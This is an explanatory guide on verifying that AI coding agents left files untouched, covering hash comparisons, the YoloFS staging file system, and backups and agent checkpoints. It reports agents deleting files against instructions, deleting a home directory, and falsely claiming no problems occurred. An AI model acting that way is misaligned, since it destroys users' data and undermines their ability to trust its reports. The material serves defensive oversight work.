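An agent's final message is poor evidence that it left the files alone. Zhong and colleagues studied reports of agents damaging or leaking files. Where the reports showed the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%. Right after erasing a file, one agent said that no problems had occurred. Where it was known whether users noticed the harm, most noticed immediately, but 10% noticed only later and 8% didn't notice at all.

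### Comparing the files before and after

A user can check a read-only task without relying on the agent by recording the state of every file before and after the run and comparing the two records. Each record needs every file's path, size, permissions and hash. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and it almost certainly changes if the contents do.

On Linux, the user can do this from the project folder, in a terminal that the agent doesn't control:

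```bash
record() {
  find . -type d -printf '%m - %p\n' -o -printf '%m %s %p %l\n' | sort -k 3
  find . -type f -exec sha256sum {} + | sort -k 2
}
record > ~/before.txt
# Run the agent in another terminal, then continue here.
record > ~/after.txt
diff ~/before.txt ~/after.txt
```

If `diff` prints nothing, the two records match. If the agent has full access, it could alter `before.txt`, so the user should keep a copy on another machine.

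Suppose that the user in the payment example finds three differences:

| File | Before | After | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| `payment.py` | 2,140 bytes, hash `9c1f…` | 2,140 bytes, hash `41d7…` | Broke the instruction |
| `tmp/run-03.log` | 18,220 bytes, hash `b07e…` | Missing | Broke the instruction, and the loss may be permanent |
| `.pytest_cache/v/cache/lastfailed` | Missing | 52 bytes, hash `e5a2…` | Usually acceptable |

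The agent edited `payment.py` without changing its size, perhaps by replacing a fee of 10 with 20, so the edit shows up only in the hash. Deleting the log also counts as a change, since the user said not to edit anything. The log's old hash can be used to check that a recovered copy is genuine, but not to restore the file.

The new cache file is a normal side effect of running pytest and is acceptable unless the folder must stay exactly as it was. It is best to decide before the run which paths may change, because afterwards it is tempting to excuse any changes you find.

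The comparison shows what changed but not who changed it. The user's own editor might have saved a file during the run, and running `git status` can update `.git/index`. The runtime's log of tool calls can help settle such cases. The comparison also misses files that the agent changed and then restored, and any changes outside the recorded folder. Zhong and colleagues found harm outside the project in 42% of the incidents and demonstrated attacks they examined, so a few other places are worth recording too, such as the shell's configuration files.

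### Why Git's status is not enough

`git status` could print the same output before and after all three changes. If the user had already edited `payment.py`, Git would list it as modified both times. Pytest configures Git to ignore its cache folder, and many projects do the same for their temporary folders.

Git also can't show an edit to an untracked file, because it has no earlier version to compare. It lists only the file's name, and the `--ignored` option does the same for ignored files. If the agent commits its changes, the status looks clean again. According to OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI*, Codex's `/diff` command shows the Git diff and untracked files. This helps with reviewing edits but doesn't solve these problems.

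Git doesn't cover files outside the repository, including most of a home directory like the one GPT-5.6 deleted in the case Willison quoted. Unless a sandbox protects the `.git` folder, the agent can also delete it and the history it contains.

### How YoloFS stages changes

Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that lets an agent work normally while keeping its changes away from the user's real files, a technique called staging. YoloFS sits between the agent's commands and the ordinary file system, and covers the whole disk, not just the project.

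If the agent runs `rm payment.py`, YoloFS marks that path as empty. The agent no longer sees the file, but the real one is still on the disk. If the agent edits the file instead, YoloFS copies it to a separate store and applies the edit to the copy. Renaming a file only changes which path points to its contents, so YoloFS doesn't have to copy anything.

YoloFS keeps these changes in a journal. When the agent finishes, the user types `yolo review` to see which files it added, changed, renamed or deleted. `yolo commit` then applies the changes to the real files, and `yolo abort` discards them. The agent can't use either command.

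By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent which files that command changed. An agent that sees an unexpected deletion can go back to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes in the journal, so the user can still inspect them and the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Staging can't undo the reading of a secret, so YoloFS also controls access to particular paths. Each path has one of five rules:

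- `allow` permits reads and writes.
- `read-only` permits reads and refuses writes.
- `write-ask` permits reads and asks the user about writes.
- `ask` asks about both.
- `deny` refuses both.

A rule for a folder applies to everything in it unless a more specific rule overrides it. When access needs the user's approval, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path and the operation. In the `cargo build` example, the user would see a request to read their private login key, which is far more informative than a request to run a build. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS blocks the operation. Only the user can change the rules.

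The kinds of damage found in the study of failures explain this combination. Of the 207 incidents and demonstrated attacks whose effects the researchers classified, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise writing files, 39% involved deletion, and 17% involved leaked secrets. Staging addresses the writes and deletions, but preventing leaks requires access rules. The percentages are approximate, partly because an AI agent first labeled most of the reports and the researchers then reviewed its labels.

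### What the YoloFS tests found

The researchers gave agents 11 routine jobs, such as running a code formatter or building a package, in which the command secretly did damage. Some commands were short scripts that the agent could read before running them, and others were compiled programs without source code.

Claude Code with YoloFS noticed the damage and reversed it in 8 of the 11 tasks. In one, a formatter deleted two documentation files and rewrote some source code. Claude had not been told to look for damage, but it saw the list of changes, went back to the previous snapshot, and only then read the script and recognised it as destructive.

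In the other three tasks, Claude accepted the damage because it looked like part of the job. In one, a deployment script copied the source folder and deleted the original, and Claude took this for normal deployment. The real files were safe because YoloFS had only staged the deletion.

Without YoloFS, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user in one. Codex's sandbox blocked the command in every task, and Codex then asked to run it outside the sandbox.

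YoloFS's *Benchmark methodology and results* scores this as 11 out of 11 for YoloFS and 0 out of 11 for Codex, which is too generous to YoloFS. In three of its successes, a person would still have had to notice the damage and reject it, and the test didn't measure whether people do. Codex also left the decision to a person, but YoloFS gives that person much better information, because its review lists the deleted files while Codex's prompt showed only the command.

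The researchers also tried 112 simple file operations, such as copying or deleting one file. With YoloFS, the agent succeeded in 99% of them, and YoloFS interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, not counting the final review. Claude Code alone succeeded in 98% with 0.9 interruptions per task, and Codex in 100% with 0.4.

In a test based on real work on the Linux kernel, YoloFS was about as fast as the ordinary file system, apart from taking 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files. OverlayFS, an existing Linux tool that can also stage changes, was 18% slower than YoloFS and couldn't handle more than about 50 snapshots. The measurements of reading and writing large files used a file that was already staged, so they don't include the time YoloFS needs to copy a large file before its first edit.

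YoloFS's practical limits are more serious. It needs a kernel module and supports only Linux 6.8 and 7.0, so it does not run on macOS or Windows. The researchers connected it to Claude Code, Copilot and Gemini CLI, but not to Codex. The projects with hidden damage had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and in a large project the agent could easily overlook one bad deletion in a long list of changes.

### Copies, snapshots and backups

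Most users will have to rely on more ordinary ways to get files back. They differ most in what they can do about a file that the agent deleted with a shell command:

| Method | Can it restore the file? |
| --- | --- |
| Disposable clone or Git worktree | The original is safe if the agent deleted only the copy |
| File-system snapshot | Yes, if the snapshot covers the file |
| Off-machine backup | Yes, as it was at the last backup |
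| Claude Code checkpoint | Usually not |
| Gemini CLI checkpoint | Only if an approved edit created a checkpoint before the deletion |
| Cline checkpoint | Yes, if the file was in the project at an earlier checkpoint |

A disposable clone protects the original only if the agent can't reach the original. The developer who told Claude Code to work on copies still lost the live files, because links in a test folder led back to them. A clone made on the same disk may also share stored history files with the original repository, which cloning with `--no-hardlinks` avoids.

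According to OpenAI's *Worktrees*, the Codex app copies uncommitted changes into a new worktree if the user starts from a branch that has them. Claude Code normally starts a new worktree from the main branch on the server, so the worktree lacks uncommitted edits and local commits.

According to Anthropic's *Run parallel sessions with worktrees*, Claude Code blocks its edit tools from changing files in the original folder, and blocks commands that run there or point Git at it. These checks don't appear to cover a plain `rm` with the full path of an original file, so a user still needs a sandbox to prevent that. Saved approvals are also a risk, because if the user answers "don't ask again" in a worktree, the rule normally applies to the original folder too and remains after the worktree is gone.

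Removing a worktree deletes any work in it. Before version 2.1.205, Claude Code on Windows could also follow a link inside the worktree and delete the folder it pointed to. The Codex app saves a snapshot before it deletes a worktree it manages.

File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs can take a snapshot of a whole folder tree, including files that Git ignores. A snapshot taken just before the run can reverse any later deletion there, whichever program caused it. Rolling back everything would also discard the user's own work since then, so it is usually better to copy the missing files out of the snapshot. Zhong and colleagues point out that users of other file systems would have to move their data first. A snapshot on the same disk is lost if the disk fails.

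An off-machine backup is the best protection against losing a home directory or a whole drive. It can't restore work done since the last backup, and it isn't safe if the agent can delete it too. PocketOS kept backups on the same volume as its live database, and deleting the volume appeared to erase both. A folder that syncs automatically is a weaker backup because deletions may sync to every device.

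### Checkpoints built into agents

Many agents save their own checkpoints, but these often cover edits much better than deletions. Claude Code saves one for every prompt, which the user can restore with `/rewind`. Anthropic warns that this doesn't track changes made by shell commands, so it normally can't restore a file deleted with `rm`. In Anthropic's developer kit, however, rewinding can reverse a shell command's change if an edit tool had already modified the same file. Rewinding also skips links and most edits by subagents, and Claude Code deletes checkpoints after about 30 days by default.

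Gemini CLI may also be unable to restore what a shell command deletes during a read-only task, though for a different reason. According to Google's *Checkpointing*, it saves the state of the whole project just before an approved edit, in a Git repository separate from the user's own. This feature is off by default. Even when it is on, a read-only task should have no approved edits, so there may be no checkpoint to return to. The `/rewind` command reverses only changes made by edit tools, according to Google's *Rewind*.

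According to Cline's *Checkpoints*, Cline saves a copy of the project after every tool use, including shell commands, and covers files that Git doesn't track. These copies can restore files deleted inside the project, but they take up a lot of space and slow the agent down in very large repositories.

GitHub has tried two ways of undoing changes in Copilot CLI. In June 2026, rewinding restored the whole workspace to a checkpoint, including files changed by shell commands. But GitHub warned that this also discarded the user's own edits and deleted any files created since the checkpoint. By September, rewinding restored only files that Copilot had changed and left the user's later edits in place.

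According to GitHub, the newer version skips files over 10 MB and saves none of a turn's changes if more than 500 files change in that turn. That makes it least useful after the largest accidents, such as the Windows case, where it couldn't have reversed the deletion of 55,550 files.

### When staging is enough

An agent that deletes `payment.py` in YoloFS has still broken the read-only instruction, but staging preserves the user's file unless the user commits the deletion. A read-only sandbox would have blocked the deletion.

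For many reviews, staging is enough, and it may work better than a strict read-only sandbox. Staging lets pytest write its cache and temporary files, which the sandbox would block, so the test is more likely to run normally. The user asked for no changes, so they can discard them all without judging each one.

The user should still read the list of changes before trusting the agent's answer. The agent might have edited `payment.py`, rerun the test, and then described how the edited version behaves, which isn't the version the user has.

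Staging is not enough if the agent can affect anything outside the staged files. Discarding the changes won't restore a remote database or take back a secret that the agent has sent to a server. Staging also gives little protection to somebody who routinely types `yolo commit` without reading the list of changes. For a strict review, YoloFS can apply its `read-only` rule to the project and stage writes to a temporary folder.
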